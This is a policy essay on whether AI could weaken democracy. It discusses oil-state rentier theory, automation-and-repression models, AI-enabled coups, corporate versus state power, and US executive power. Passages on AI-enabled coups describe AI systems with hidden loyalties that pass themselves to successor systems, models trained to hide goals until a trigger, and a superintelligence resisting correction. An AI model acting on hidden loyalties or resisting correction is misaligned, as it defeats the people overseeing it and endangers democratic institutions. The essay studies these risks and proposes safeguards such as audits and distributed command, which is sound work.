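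The narrower claim that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer is easier to defend, and Ross (2013) concludes in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* that the evidence for it is robust. That evidence gives less reason to expect oil, or anything like it, to turn an established democracy into an autocracy.

### The Gulf monarchies, Equatorial Guinea and Norway

People who apply this theory to AI sometimes exaggerate how badly oil states treat their citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on their citizens.

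*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on AI and political power, cites a more useful comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat ruled each country for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period, while a small circle around the president kept most of the money.

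Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to rulers' fear of rebellion. When Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970, rebels held much of the southern province of Dhofar, so he had good reason to win people over. Oil income lets a ruler neglect the population, but it also lets a frightened ruler be generous without giving up any power. Von Knebel suggests that autocracies like those of the Gulf could be the most stable kind in an automated world, because they would have some of the popular support that democracies have. Their citizens might live well without having any way to make the government keep providing for them.

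Norway also has a great deal of oil, and it is one of the world's most secure democracies. Drago and Laine put its oil fund at over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom they quote, stresses that before Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with a capable civil service, little corruption, working courts and a press that scrutinised these institutions. Similarly, in a recent economic model summarised by Princeton University, regions with more human and social capital before extraction begins are much more likely to escape the resource curse, though a fall in commodity prices can still push a diversified region into dependence.

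Norway may not be an isolated case, either. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. Venezuela is a reason not to rely too heavily on this finding. It held competitive elections for four decades while living largely on oil, then lost its democracy under Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro.

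A more basic limitation of Norway as a guide to AI is that its government has always needed its people. Oil provides about 30 percent of the state's revenue, compared with about 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, so the Norwegian state still relies heavily on taxpayers. It also relies on Norwegians to staff the army, the police and the civil service. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can handle large oil revenues, but not how one would fare if the state no longer needed its people.

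### From oil to AI

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued in his 2021 essay "Is Democracy a Fad?" that democracy will probably recede. His starting point was that states have existed for about five thousand years, but democracy was very rare for nearly all of that time and became common only in the last two hundred years or so. Some small Greek states were close to democratic for a couple of centuries before the trend reversed. Garfinkel thought there was roughly a four in five chance that, a thousand years from now, a much smaller share of people would live under democracy than today, assuming that people and states still exist.

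The base rate alone is weak evidence. Christianity, Islam and the state were all new once and have lasted more than a thousand years, and Garfinkel did not count how often a trend survives after its first two centuries. Nearly all the dictatorships in the historical record also ruled farming societies, so they are a poor guide to the future of industrial countries unless something makes those countries resemble farming societies again.

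Garfinkel thought automation could do that. In a farming society, a few families owned the land, and ordinary people often wanted to divide it among themselves. Industrial wealth was harder to divide and easier to move abroad, and factory owners gained from having educated workers, so democracy became less threatening to elites. Resisting it also became more dangerous, because workers now lived in cities and served in mass armies.

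With full automation, most people would live on welfare payments or investments, and the rich would gain nothing from educating them. Redistributing wealth would be simpler and would harm production less, so elites would have more to lose from democracy. They would also have less to fear from ending it, because strikes and refusals to serve in the army would be useless. Garfinkel described the present as a valley between industrialisation and automation, with unusually good conditions for democracy.

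Von Knebel adds that oil wealth cannot leave the country, so its owners cannot avoid heavy taxes by moving it, which gives them more reason to oppose democracy. It is unclear whether this applies to AI, because data centres are also hard to move, but a company can copy its software to another country in hours.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how governments could stop answering to citizens without anyone planning it. It argues that a state serves its people partly because they vote and protest, and partly because it needs their labour and cooperation. The effect of that need is easy to overlook because every state so far has had it. Even autocracies have had to educate their workers, and the paper suggests that this helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies about two generations later.

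Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this dependence in taxation, security and law. A government that taxed AI companies would have less reason to care whether its citizens were productive. Automated forces, unlike soldiers and police, might never refuse an order. Officials and judges could lose their discretion in applying the law if AI systems drafted and interpreted laws too complex for people to understand. Governments would adopt these systems because they were cheaper, because rival states had them, and because software, unlike an ambitious official, does not build its own power base.

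Elections could continue throughout. Politicians would still formally make the decisions, but they might rely on AI systems to determine which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law meant. This would be harder to notice and organise against than a cancelled election.

Drago and Laine call the resulting incentive the "intelligence curse". They think it would be stronger than the effect of oil because AI keeps improving, does not run out, and can replace the people who staff the government as well as those who fund it. They suggest the curse would be taking hold if revenue from AI and a few related companies grew until a country's accounts looked like those of an oil state. For comparison, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. Norway's accounts already look somewhat like an oil state's, though,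 so the share of revenue is at best an early warning.

The comparison with oil also depends on how scarce good AI is. If many companies sold similar systems, competition would push prices down towards costs, and most of the benefit would go to the people and businesses that used them. The government would have little rent to fund itself with. Workers might still lose their jobs, but the state would have to raise money from a much wider range of businesses.

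### Concessions and repression

An example with invented numbers shows how automation and policing could combine. Suppose a country's output is 100 and a successful revolt would leave the masses with 50, because fighting destroys part of the economy. A failed revolt would leave them with nothing. They revolt if they expect to get more from it than from wages and any payment the elite offers.

| | Wages | Chance that a revolt succeeds | Expected value of a revolt | Payment needed to prevent it |
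|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60 | 1 in 2 | 25 | None |
| After automation | 10 | 1 in 2 | 25 | About 15 |
| After automation, with automated policing | 10 | 1 in 10 | 5 | None |

In this example, people earn too much before automation to risk a revolt. When automation cuts their wages to 10, the elite has to pay them about 15 to prevent one. Once automated policing lowers a revolt's chance of success below one in five, the elite no longer has to pay them anything, so it would gain from any policing system that did this for less than 15.

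These figures are based on output staying the same, which is a pessimistic assumption about AI. If output grew to 1,000 and a successful revolt left people with 500, even a one in ten chance of success would be worth 50. The elite would have to pay people 40, only 4 percent of output, to bring their total to 50. Growth could therefore make concessions both necessary and cheap, though people would still have less than they used to earn.

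The odds of a revolt might also stay the same or rise. Von Knebel cites a forecast that autonomous weapons will become widely available to non-state groups within two decades. Goldstein and Salib note that new weapons could make citizens more dangerous to their rulers, and that AI systems with their own goals might come into conflict with the leaders they were supposed to protect. Either threat could help keep governments responsive by restoring some of their leaders' fear of losing power, but relying on such threats would be frightening.

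Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, analyse the choice between concessions and force in a formal model. The government acts only for the owners of capital, such as machines and software. Workers decide whether to join a revolt, which succeeds if enough of them take part, and the owners then lose everything. In the simplest version:

chance that the government survives = total wages ÷ (β × total income from capital)

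Here β measures how rewarding it is to take part in a successful revolt. Workers have more reason to revolt when wages are low, because they have little to lose, and when profits are high, because they have more to win.

Suppose the government's only tool is a limit on automation. The owners' expected income is their income from capital multiplied by the chance that they keep it. Income from capital cancels out of this product, leaving total wages divided by β. A government that cared only about the owners would therefore choose the level of automation that maximizes total wages.

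That changes when the government has other tools. It can tax everyone and provide public services that rebels would lose, but these have to become more generous as automation cuts wages. Repression costs a fixed share of output and keeps the chance of a successful revolt low, however unequal the country becomes. More automation therefore makes repression more attractive, and repression makes it safe to automate further. Unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive, a country that keeps accumulating capital ends up with repression, sometimes after a period of redistribution. The result is the same even if companies can invent new work for people.

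Near full automation, the owners do better under repression than under redistribution if repression costs less than about half of output and nearly always works. A government that redistributes takes about half of output in tax, and the owners still risk losing the rest. The Taiwanese estimate of China's spending on "stability maintenance" in 2019 comes to a little over 1 percent of Chinese GDP. Repression causes other losses, such as lower investment and the departure of talented people, but they would have to be enormous to bring the total to half of output. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that AI may also make repression cheaper.

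The model is less convincing about how rulers respond to threats. In the model, a stronger threat makes a government more likely to choose repression, and no government combines repression with redistribution. Oman's sultan did both, fighting the rebels while he built clinics and schools. History also suggests that politics matters as much as cost. Acemoglu and colleagues mention that the Mexican state repressed miners who feared losing their jobs, while the American authorities responded to the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 by finding new ways to compensate workers.

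### Who would own the AI

Goldstein and Salib think the comparison with oil states is mistaken. Their most direct objection is that Beblawi's theory requires income from abroad, whereas AI would mostly produce wealth at home. They quote him: "The existence of an internal rent, even substantial, is not sufficient."

They are right about what Beblawi wrote, but his condition that the income come from abroad assumed that producing wealth at home required workers at home. That condition would no longer matter if machines did the producing. A country whose data centres and robots made nearly everything could earn all its income domestically and still need few of its people. The objection is a good one while AI does only part of the work, but it gets weaker as automation nears completion.

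Goldstein and Salib also argue that taxing private companies is unlike owning an oil field, because the owners of AI could refuse to pay or threaten to stop production, much as workers can strike. The government would therefore still depend on citizens, but only on those who owned AI, who might be very few. An owners' strike is also easier to break than a workers' strike, because a government can seize a data centre and keep it running with a small staff.

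Goldstein and Salib write that if one company owned all the AI, a democracy could easily expropriate it and share out the proceeds, because nearly all voters would gain. But the government would then own its main source of income outright, as the Gulf monarchies do. If Ross and his co-author are right, oil began to hold back democracy when governments took control of it in the 1970s. Expropriation would help citizens only if they could still vote the government out afterwards.

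In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho presents a merger of AI companies and the state as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. Governments desperate for growth and worried about rivals give AI companies special legal treatment, and the companies absorb much of the economy and become part of the security state. Elites then have no reason to support a basic income and good reason to undo reforms such as public education. If this happened, the owners whom Goldstein and Salib expect to restrain the government would be running it.

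Goldstein and Salib argue more convincingly that policy can change the pattern of ownership that AI first produces. They criticise Kulveit and colleagues for saying little about who owns AI, and distinguish four possibilities: the government controls a single system, a few companies compete, systems are cheap enough for almost anyone to own, or AI agents own themselves. If the government redistributes generously, more people can afford to buy a share of the AI economy, and the state then relies on more people for its taxes.

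Broad share ownership, however, would not replace the leverage people once had as workers. A striking nurse withholds work that the hospital cannot easily replace, but someone with a few shares in an AI company cannot switch off its computers and can only sell the shares or complain at a meeting. Broad ownership would still be worth having, because it would give people an income and a reason to defend property rights.

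*Token Taxes* urges governments to tax AI early, while they still have an incentive to look after their citizens. This advice seems sound, even if the paper's view of Oman is too pessimistic. Governments can repeal a tax, but they find it politically difficult to end a well-established payment to most of the electorate.

### Voters without economic power

Goldstein and Salib's case depends mostly on the vote. Voters do not want to starve, they argue, and democracies have responded to such pressure with taxes and transfers. Redistribution would also keep ordinary people as the economy's main customers, so companies would still have to make what those people wanted. Economists are already comparing ways to redistribute. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), for example, models how different policies would affect inequality as AI goes from being a tool to doing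 all essential work.

*What is Work For?* (2026) examines why people hurt by automation often vote for right-wing populists even though they stand to gain from redistribution. It explores whether the reason is that work gives people more than money. If so, a party that promised to bring jobs back might beat one that offered a generous income. Goldstein and Salib can fairly answer that earlier automation hurt a minority of voters, while advanced AI could affect almost everyone. A majority with no wages would probably demand money, whatever else it wanted. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* predicts that voters who feel shut out of a boom will be furious and may prevent it from happening.

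All of this assumes that elections still bind the government. Goldstein and Salib use selectorate theory to argue that a leader who needs a majority must look after a majority. But the theory takes the rules as given, so it does not explain why a leader would keep them once they became inconvenient. *Democracy Isn't Ready for the AI Revolution* makes the broader criticism that parties, courts and civil society depend on the underlying distribution of power.

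Goldstein and Salib partly answer the worry that elections would continue but lose their meaning. They argue that voters who don't understand a law written by an AI system can still notice that their lives are getting worse and vote the government out. This works if the new government can change course, which would be doubtful if it relied on the same AI systems for advice and had no officials able to check them.

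Democracy kept spreading after the age of the mass army, which is somewhat reassuring. But governments in those decades still needed taxpayers, officials and police. Advanced AI could reduce the need for all of them within a few years of each other, and no democracy has been through that.

The owners of AI would also have a growing motive to end elections. In an extension of their model, Acemoglu and colleagues suppose that a democracy taxes everyone at the highest rate it can enforce. Near full automation, the owners would prefer a coup to any tax rate above about 15 percent if repression costs 10 percent of output and leaves a 5 percent chance of a successful revolt. Many rich democracies already collect a third or more of national income in tax. The model assumes that the owners can organise a coup whenever they want one, so it shows who would gain from overthrowing a democracy but not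 whether they could do it.

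## A coup carried out with AI in an established democracy

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law, banned political activity and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. South Koreans had chosen their presidents in free elections since 1987. Their constitution lets a majority of the Assembly end martial law, so Yoon needed to keep the lawmakers from voting.

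Yoon's attempt to impose martial law failed because too many people got in his way. An officer who controlled the airspace over Seoul held up the special forces' helicopters because nobody would tell him what the flight was for. Lawmakers climbed over the National Assembly's fence, their staff piled furniture against the doors, and a crowd gathered outside. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out of the chamber, but his troops did not do it. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 of the 300 lawmakers voted to end martial law, including 18 from Yoon's own party. Yoon agreed to lift it before dawn, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office four months later.

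In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the owners of capital can stage a coup whenever they would gain from it. But Yoon, who was commander-in-chief, could not get his soldiers to clear the National Assembly building. The danger that AI poses to established democracies depends largely on whether it could carry out the orders in a coup that soldiers would not.

### Coups as coordination problems

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh explains why a little reluctance among officers can make a coup fail. In his account, most officers want above all to be on the winning side and to avoid fighting other soldiers. Each tries to guess what the others will do, and a coup succeeds when enough of them expect it to. Plotters hurry to capture broadcasting stations because announcing that they control the country may persuade enough officers to make it true. Coups led by top generals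 succeed more often than those led by junior officers, partly because generals can use the ordinary chain of command to convince officers that the coup will succeed.

Suppose a battalion commander faces these outcomes, with invented numbers in which higher is better:

| | Coup succeeds | Coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| Commander joins | 10 | −100 |
| Commander stays loyal | −20 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the coup succeeds, joining is worth 10p − 100(1 − p) and staying loyal is worth −20p. Joining is better only if p is above 100/130, or about 77 percent. A commander who puts the probability at 60 percent will therefore stay loyal, and if most commanders think the same, the coup will fail.

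In South Korea, television and phone cameras showed lawmakers entering the National Assembly building, so officers could see that the coup was in trouble. This was probably not the only reason it failed. Some officers seem to have held back because they thought their orders were illegal, and the planning was poor. Yoon needed the officers' help, whatever their reasons for withholding it. If he had been able to use machines built to obey him instead, their obedience would not have depended on whether he seemed likely to win.

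### How AI could replace supporters

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, is the most detailed study of this danger. An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by a small group that uses AI in place of the many human supporters earlier plotters needed. The researchers consider AI that is better than the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. AI was far less capable than this when they published the report in April 2025.

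They cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that by 2030 the largest AI company will have enough chips for about 10²³ calculations per second. Estimates of what a human brain does range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI needed no more computation than a brain to do the same work, then:

number of AI workers = 10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million, or 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion

The gap between these answers shows how rough the calculation is. But even the lower figure would give one company the equivalent of a million experts working around the clock, and nobody would have to recruit them into a plot.

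The danger of a coup would remain even if researchers solved "alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, because a well-aligned system might do what a plotter intended.

Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make a coup more likely. One is that AI workers might be loyal only to a leader. A military that fears a rival might rush robots into service, and a head of state who is legally commander-in-chief could reasonably insist that they obey his orders. The developers might train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so nobody would know which they would follow until the two conflicted.

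South Korea's crisis shows how hard that conflict could be to resolve. The president can legally declare martial law in a war or a comparable emergency. A robot trained to obey only lawful orders would have had to decide on the spot whether such an emergency existed, while the Constitutional Court took four months to rule on Yoon's conduct. The soldiers did not settle the legal question either, but their hesitation gave the lawmakers time to vote.

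AI systems might also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve the army or the government while working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think the person most likely to create such systems is the chief executive of an AI company, especially once AI does most of the company's research and few employees remain to notice. Those systems could then build the same loyalty into others they help develop, including some that the military later buys. Researchers have already trained models to conceal a goal until a particular signal appears, but those deceptions were simple. In 2025 it would have been very hard to put a sophisticated one into a major model without anyone noticing. This is the most speculative part of the report, because it requires concealment to improve faster than detection, and AI will help with both.

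The third danger is that a few people might have exclusive access to the most powerful systems. If a president's opponents had equally good AI, they could use it to spot his legal tricks and defend their computers. Davidson and colleagues expect access to narrow because building the best models keeps getting more expensive and companies use new models internally before releasing them. Once AI did the research, fewer of a company's employees would need access, but the chief executive could still demand it.

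Evidence up to 2025 was mixed on whether advanced AI would be concentrated in a few groups. Each year, the cost of training the most advanced models rose about 2.5 times, while the computation needed to reach any given level of ability fell by a factor of three. By one count, four groups trained models near the leading edge between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty did so afterwards. The case for concentration therefore depends heavily on what happens when AI automates AI research. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress in the first four months after full automation. In that case, a rival four months behind would trail the leader by about as much as GPT-2 trailed ChatGPT.

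### Seizing power by force

Davidson and colleagues describe four ways in which plotters could get control of armed machines, and propose a rule against each:

| Route | Who might use it | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI openly answers to one person | A head of state or senior officer | No individual may command enough military AI to stage a coup |
| Military AI has a hidden loyalty | An AI company executive | Militaries develop their systems with AI from several independent companies |
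| Plotters hack military AI | Anyone whose hacking AI is far better than the defenders' | Defenders use the best AI to secure critical systems before its wide release |
| Plotters build weapons quickly and in secret | A head of state or company executive | Several government bodies oversee weapons development |

The first three routes require the military to have deployed autonomous weapons. The last does not, but it requires AI that can run factories as well as design weapons, and someone might notice the factories.

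Plotters might not need to control the whole military. Sixty soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, but such cases are a weak guide to rich democracies. Singh argues that a tiny force wins because the rest of the army expects it to win and stays out of the way. Officers in an established democracy usually expect one another to defend the constitution, so a few hundred robots around a parliament might provoke resistance instead of deterring it. Plotters would probably need enough machines to make resistance look hopeless, or a way to disable the forces that stayed loyal.

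People who seized power with AI could be harder to remove than earlier juntas, because AI could replace striking workers and, eventually, the allies who helped the leader take power. Davidson and colleagues also worry that whoever seized the country with the most advanced AI could then dominate the rest of the world.

### Backsliding under an elected leader

An elected leader can reach much the same position without robots through democratic backsliding, in which an elected government gradually weakens elections, rights or the institutions that restrain it. This is often safer for the leader than a coup. CIVICUS's *Autocracy by legal means* (2026) describes presidents who have stayed in office by rewriting or reinterpreting constitutions, and who avoided the international penalties that usually follow a coup. In Zimbabwe, for example, parliament rather than voters will now choose the president.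 These presidents did not need AI, and they also relied on conventional repression.

AI could make backsliding easier because governments have many legal powers that they lack the staff to use. A tax authority that can investigate a thousand people a year has to choose its cases carefully. With cheap AI investigators, it could examine every donor to the opposition and prosecute everyone who had made a mistake. Each case might be lawful, even if the authority ignored the same mistakes by the president's friends. A leader could also use AI to replace officials who might refuse such work or tell a newspaper about it, to find gaps in the constitution, or to write more effective propaganda.

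Backsliding usually takes years, which gives opponents time to recover. Poland's governing party spent eight years weakening the courts and turning public television into its mouthpiece, but voters removed it from power in 2023. AI would be most dangerous if it helped a government that had won an ordinary election make itself unbeatable by the next one.

Selective prosecution deserves more attention than the more dramatic routes to a coup. The full scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups* involves a leader with superhuman political advice, but selective prosecution requires only AI that can read files and draft documents competently. It also doesn't require anyone to plan a coup at the start. A leader could automate a ministry to save money and later find it useful that nobody there can refuse an order.

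### Estimates of the risk

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by a writer using the name nonplus (2026), is the most recent attempt to compare these routes. It appeared in Forethought's newsletter on 26 November 2026 and estimates a chance of about 23 percent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment.

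Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are:

- an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI
- the head of a democratic government joins forces with a leading AI company.

Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8 percent, roughly a third of the total. nonplus rates them lower mainly because a company would have to get past its own government, which could notice that the company was becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

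The numbers combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Small changes in such inputs can change the result a lot. A route that required three steps would have a 12.5 percent chance if each step had a 50 percent chance, about 22 percent if each had 60 percent, and about 34 percent if each had 70 percent. Few people could say with confidence which of those inputs was right for something that has never happened.

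The 23 percent estimate is also conditional on both assumptions holding. Someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance of that would put the risk at about 11.5 percent, plus any risk if they don't hold. The ranking of the routes is more useful than the total because people can debate the reasoning behind it. A president already has an army, a legal claim to obedience and the power to coerce companies, whereas a chief executive would have to acquire all of these without the president noticing.

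### Could a company overpower a state?

In *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra takes the danger from companies more seriously. She notes that the leading companies had been within a few months of one another for the previous couple of years. A gap of a few months would matter much more if AI sped up AI research. At the pace in Davidson's scenario, three years of progress in four months, research would move nine times as fast as before, so a three-month lead would equal 27 months of progress at the old rate.

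Cotra thinks such a company could become powerful in two ways. The police and the military might come to depend on its AI for protection against other AI. If that AI were loyal to the chief executive, the state would be relying on systems that only appeared to serve it. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the American military.

Companies start with far less power than states. No company earns as much as 1 percent of world GDP, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. Their data centres are large and use enormous amounts of electricity, and the state can surround them or cut off the power. One of Cotra's readers, under the name Linch, thought partial or full nationalisation much more likely than a corporate coup, with the executive branch controlling how the companies trained their models. Nationalisation would prevent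 a corporate coup, but it would also give a president the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear.

The disagreement is mostly about speed and secrecy. Antitrust cases take years, but a president who saw a military threat would not wait for a court ruling, so a company would have to get from a commercial lead to military superiority before anyone in government understood its capabilities. This seems unlikely if progress takes years and outsiders can test the models, but it is harder to rule out if the decisive progress takes months and happens inside the company.

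### Does superintelligence end democracy by default?

Some people who worry about AI go further and claim that superintelligence would end liberal democracy by default, even if it were perfectly aligned and a democracy built it. They argue that liberal democracy depends on a balance of power, which exists because no single person can defeat everyone else, and that whoever controlled a superintelligence could. If the head of a government AI project refused to hand it over, the project could ignore any law Congress passed and the superintelligence could defeat the army if the president sent it, so democracy would survive only if the person in control chose to keep it.

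This argument has two exceptions. AI might improve slowly, with control widely spread at every stage and no new generation strong enough to overpower all the copies of the previous one. Or the superintelligence might protect democracy and refuse orders to violate people's rights. It would then have to resist being changed, so people might be unable to correct a mistake in its design.

The obvious objection is that if several companies and countries had systems of similar strength, none could simply defeat the rest. A country that was behind might also still have nuclear weapons. The argument is strongest if one project gets very far ahead very quickly. That could happen, but calling it the default takes a side in the disagreement between Cotra and her critics about speed.

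Military superiority has also often failed to produce political control. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but it could not keep the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe or stop it from building its own bomb. The United States and its allies had overwhelming firepower in Afghanistan for twenty years, but the Taliban retook the country in 2021. Governing requires information and cooperation from many people, which bombing does not provide.

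The Americans left Afghanistan partly because voters were tired of the war, and they depended on Afghan soldiers who stopped fighting. A ruler with AI soldiers and officials would have neither problem. History therefore gives good reason to doubt that better weapons alone would be enough to control a country, but much less reason to doubt that a superintelligence could do it if it could also police and administer the country. The claim that democracy would end by default is too strong, but it is right that the usual remedies, a court order or a new law, depend on somebody being able to enforce them.

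### Rules, audits and shared access

Davidson and colleagues believe that safeguards could make the risk very low if work on them began immediately. They want AI companies to put rules against helping with coups into their contracts with governments and their model specifications, which describe how a model should behave. The basic rule is that AI should follow the law. Cotra similarly proposes requiring companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company.

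AI could be better than people at refusing illegal orders, since a well-trained system might refuse every time, where a frightened conscript may obey. But a general duty to follow the law would have been hard to apply on the night of Yoon's declaration, and a narrower rule would have been much easier. South Korea's constitution lets martial law restrict the press and the courts but gives the president no power to stop the Assembly from meeting. A robot prohibited from keeping lawmakers out of parliament would not have needed to decide whether there was an emergency. Specific prohibitions will miss some cases, but they leave less room for a clever lawyer or AI adviser to persuade the system to obey.

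The rule that no single person may command enough military AI to stage a coup looks even more valuable. It would work even if the AI were bad at interpreting the law, because a plotter would still need several commanders to agree. Presidents will dislike the rule, since it limits a commander-in-chief's authority and could slow the response to an attack. Governments would have to adopt it before they deployed military AI widely, while soldiers still had the power to insist on it.

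Contracts are weaker protection. Although a government cannot rewrite a company's terms by itself, as Davidson and colleagues point out, it can threaten the company or switch to a more compliant one. They concede that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they propose. Their best answer is that many leaders would act only if given an easy opportunity, so making it difficult to seize power could prevent most attempts. This is plausible for a leader who drifts towards autocracy, but less so for one who is determined from the start.

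Audits are the main defence against hidden loyalties. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. Teams that could examine the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. Auditors therefore need access to the data and the code, but companies have strong commercial reasons to refuse it. Auditors also need tools nearly as good as the company's own, so if one company were years ahead of everybody else, there might be no outsider able to inspect its models.

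Current arrangements in the United States fall well short of this. On 29 September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the job of receiving reports or imposing penalties. A board is poorly placed to police a chief executive. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. In a company run mostly by AI, a chief executive might not need the staff's support to resist the board.

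Davidson and colleagues also want legislators from all major parties, auditors and other independent bodies to have access to powerful AI, so that no small group has it alone. Cotra would go further and make companies sell any model they use internally. Both proposals conflict with the need to keep dangerous abilities away from terrorists and hostile states. Davidson and colleagues sensibly treat abilities differently. They would share strategic advice widely, give hacking tools first to the people who secure critical systems, and have several government bodies monitor weapons design. Even with access to the same model, a company that can run a million copies would have a large advantage over a legislature that can afford a thousand.

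Shared access to AI would help most against backsliding, where opponents need to spot a legal manoeuvre early and explain it to the public. It would do little to stop armed robots. A legislature must also be willing to act. The opposition controlled the Assembly that voted against Yoon, but a president whose party has a loyal majority may face no such vote.

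## AI and executive power in the United States

South Korea's lawmakers stopped Yoon because most of them were willing to use their powers. In the United States, Nord and colleagues found that Congress's constraints on the president weakened sharply in 2025, and they no longer rate the country a liberal democracy. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so the United States is a good case for studying whether AI is making an old democracy less liberal.

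The rating is open to dispute. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that the experts behind such scores may have become more pessimistic even where democracy had not got worse. When they looked at facts that require less judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, they found little sign of a worldwide decline. Their objection is fair for small changes in a global average, but less persuasive for the United States in 2025, because the problem there was with Congress rather than elections, and there is no simple way to measure how far a legislature restrains a president.

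Even if the rating is right, AI may have had little to do with it. A rough test is whether the government could have done the same thing at a similar cost without AI. Congress, for example, can defer to a president without AI.

### The human limits on a president

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025) makes the strongest case that AI will matter in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, an October lecture. He argues that practical constraints have limited presidents more than the Constitution has. A president has only so many officials, they have to choose which cases to pursue, and some of them resist. Rozenshtein learned how hard the federal bureaucracy is to govern as a lawyer in the Justice Department. He thinks AI that already exists, or is only a few years away, could make it governable.

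The executive branch has nearly three million employees, and Rozenshtein estimates that even a diligent president can follow only 20 or 30 issues. People the president has never met handle the rest. An AI model trained on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts could check every memo against the president's likely wishes. It could also predict the president's view on matters the president has never heard of, such as a particular wetlands permit. The Trump administration took a small step in this direction when the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), its cost-cutting team, used a Meta language model to sort federal employees' replies to an early 2025 resignation offer.

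AI could also remove the need for discretion in enforcing the law. Suppose a law sets a fine of $10,000 and officials have time to pursue one violation in a hundred. The average fine per violation is then $100. Software that catches every violation would raise that average to $10,000 without any change in the law. Rozenshtein points out that Congress often sets harsh penalties because it expects officials to ignore minor cases. A president could defend total enforcement as a duty, since the Constitution requires presidents to see that the laws are faithfully executed.

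The last limit is that officials can refuse orders. LawAI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda that Rozenshtein co-wrote, suggests that AI systems would resist unlawful or unpopular orders less than officials do.

There is a respectable argument against bureaucratic resistance. The Supreme Court has stressed that only the president and vice president are elected by the whole nation, and supporters of the "unitary executive" theory conclude that the president should control everyone in the executive branch. On this view, an official who stalls a lawful policy frustrates the voters who chose it. Rozenshtein thinks this reasoning is poor, but bureaucratic resistance can block good policies as easily as illegal ones. The argument is much weaker as a defence of unlawful orders, because voters also elect Congress, and a president who ignores its laws overrides that choice.

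Rozenshtein's picture of enforcement is less convincing. He imagines software that identifies everyone who has overstayed a visa and immigration officers who carry out its millions of instructions. Software can easily list their names, but the government still needs officers to make arrests, places to hold people and judges to hear their cases. For now, AI is more likely to help a president choose targets than to help the government pursue everybody.

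### Federal data and immigration enforcement

An executive order of 20 March 2025 directed federal agencies to remove barriers to sharing data and to give full access to their unclassified records to officials designated by the president or agency heads. The administration said that separate databases hid waste and fraud, which is a real problem. An agency that cannot see death records, for example, may go on paying benefits to the dead. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, estimated that fraud costs the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year.

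Separate databases also limit what any one official can learn about a person. Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974, after the Watergate scandal, partly to stop agencies from freely using information that people had given them for another purpose. People are more likely to give a tax office their real address if they think the police will not see it.

In April 2025 the tax agency tested this limit by agreeing to help Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) find people it wanted to deport. ICE later asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people and received about 47,000. The administration argued that tax law allows such sharing for criminal investigations and that many of these people were under orders to leave the country. That November a federal judge in Washington, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, put the policy on hold because the tax agency had probably broken confidentiality law.

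AI adds more when records are photographs, free text, or too numerous for analysts to read than when the task is matching a name in one database to an address in another, which does not require AI. In April 2025 ICE gave the software company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system to help select people for deportation and track whether they leave. Immigration officers also use a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that compares a person's face with government photographs.

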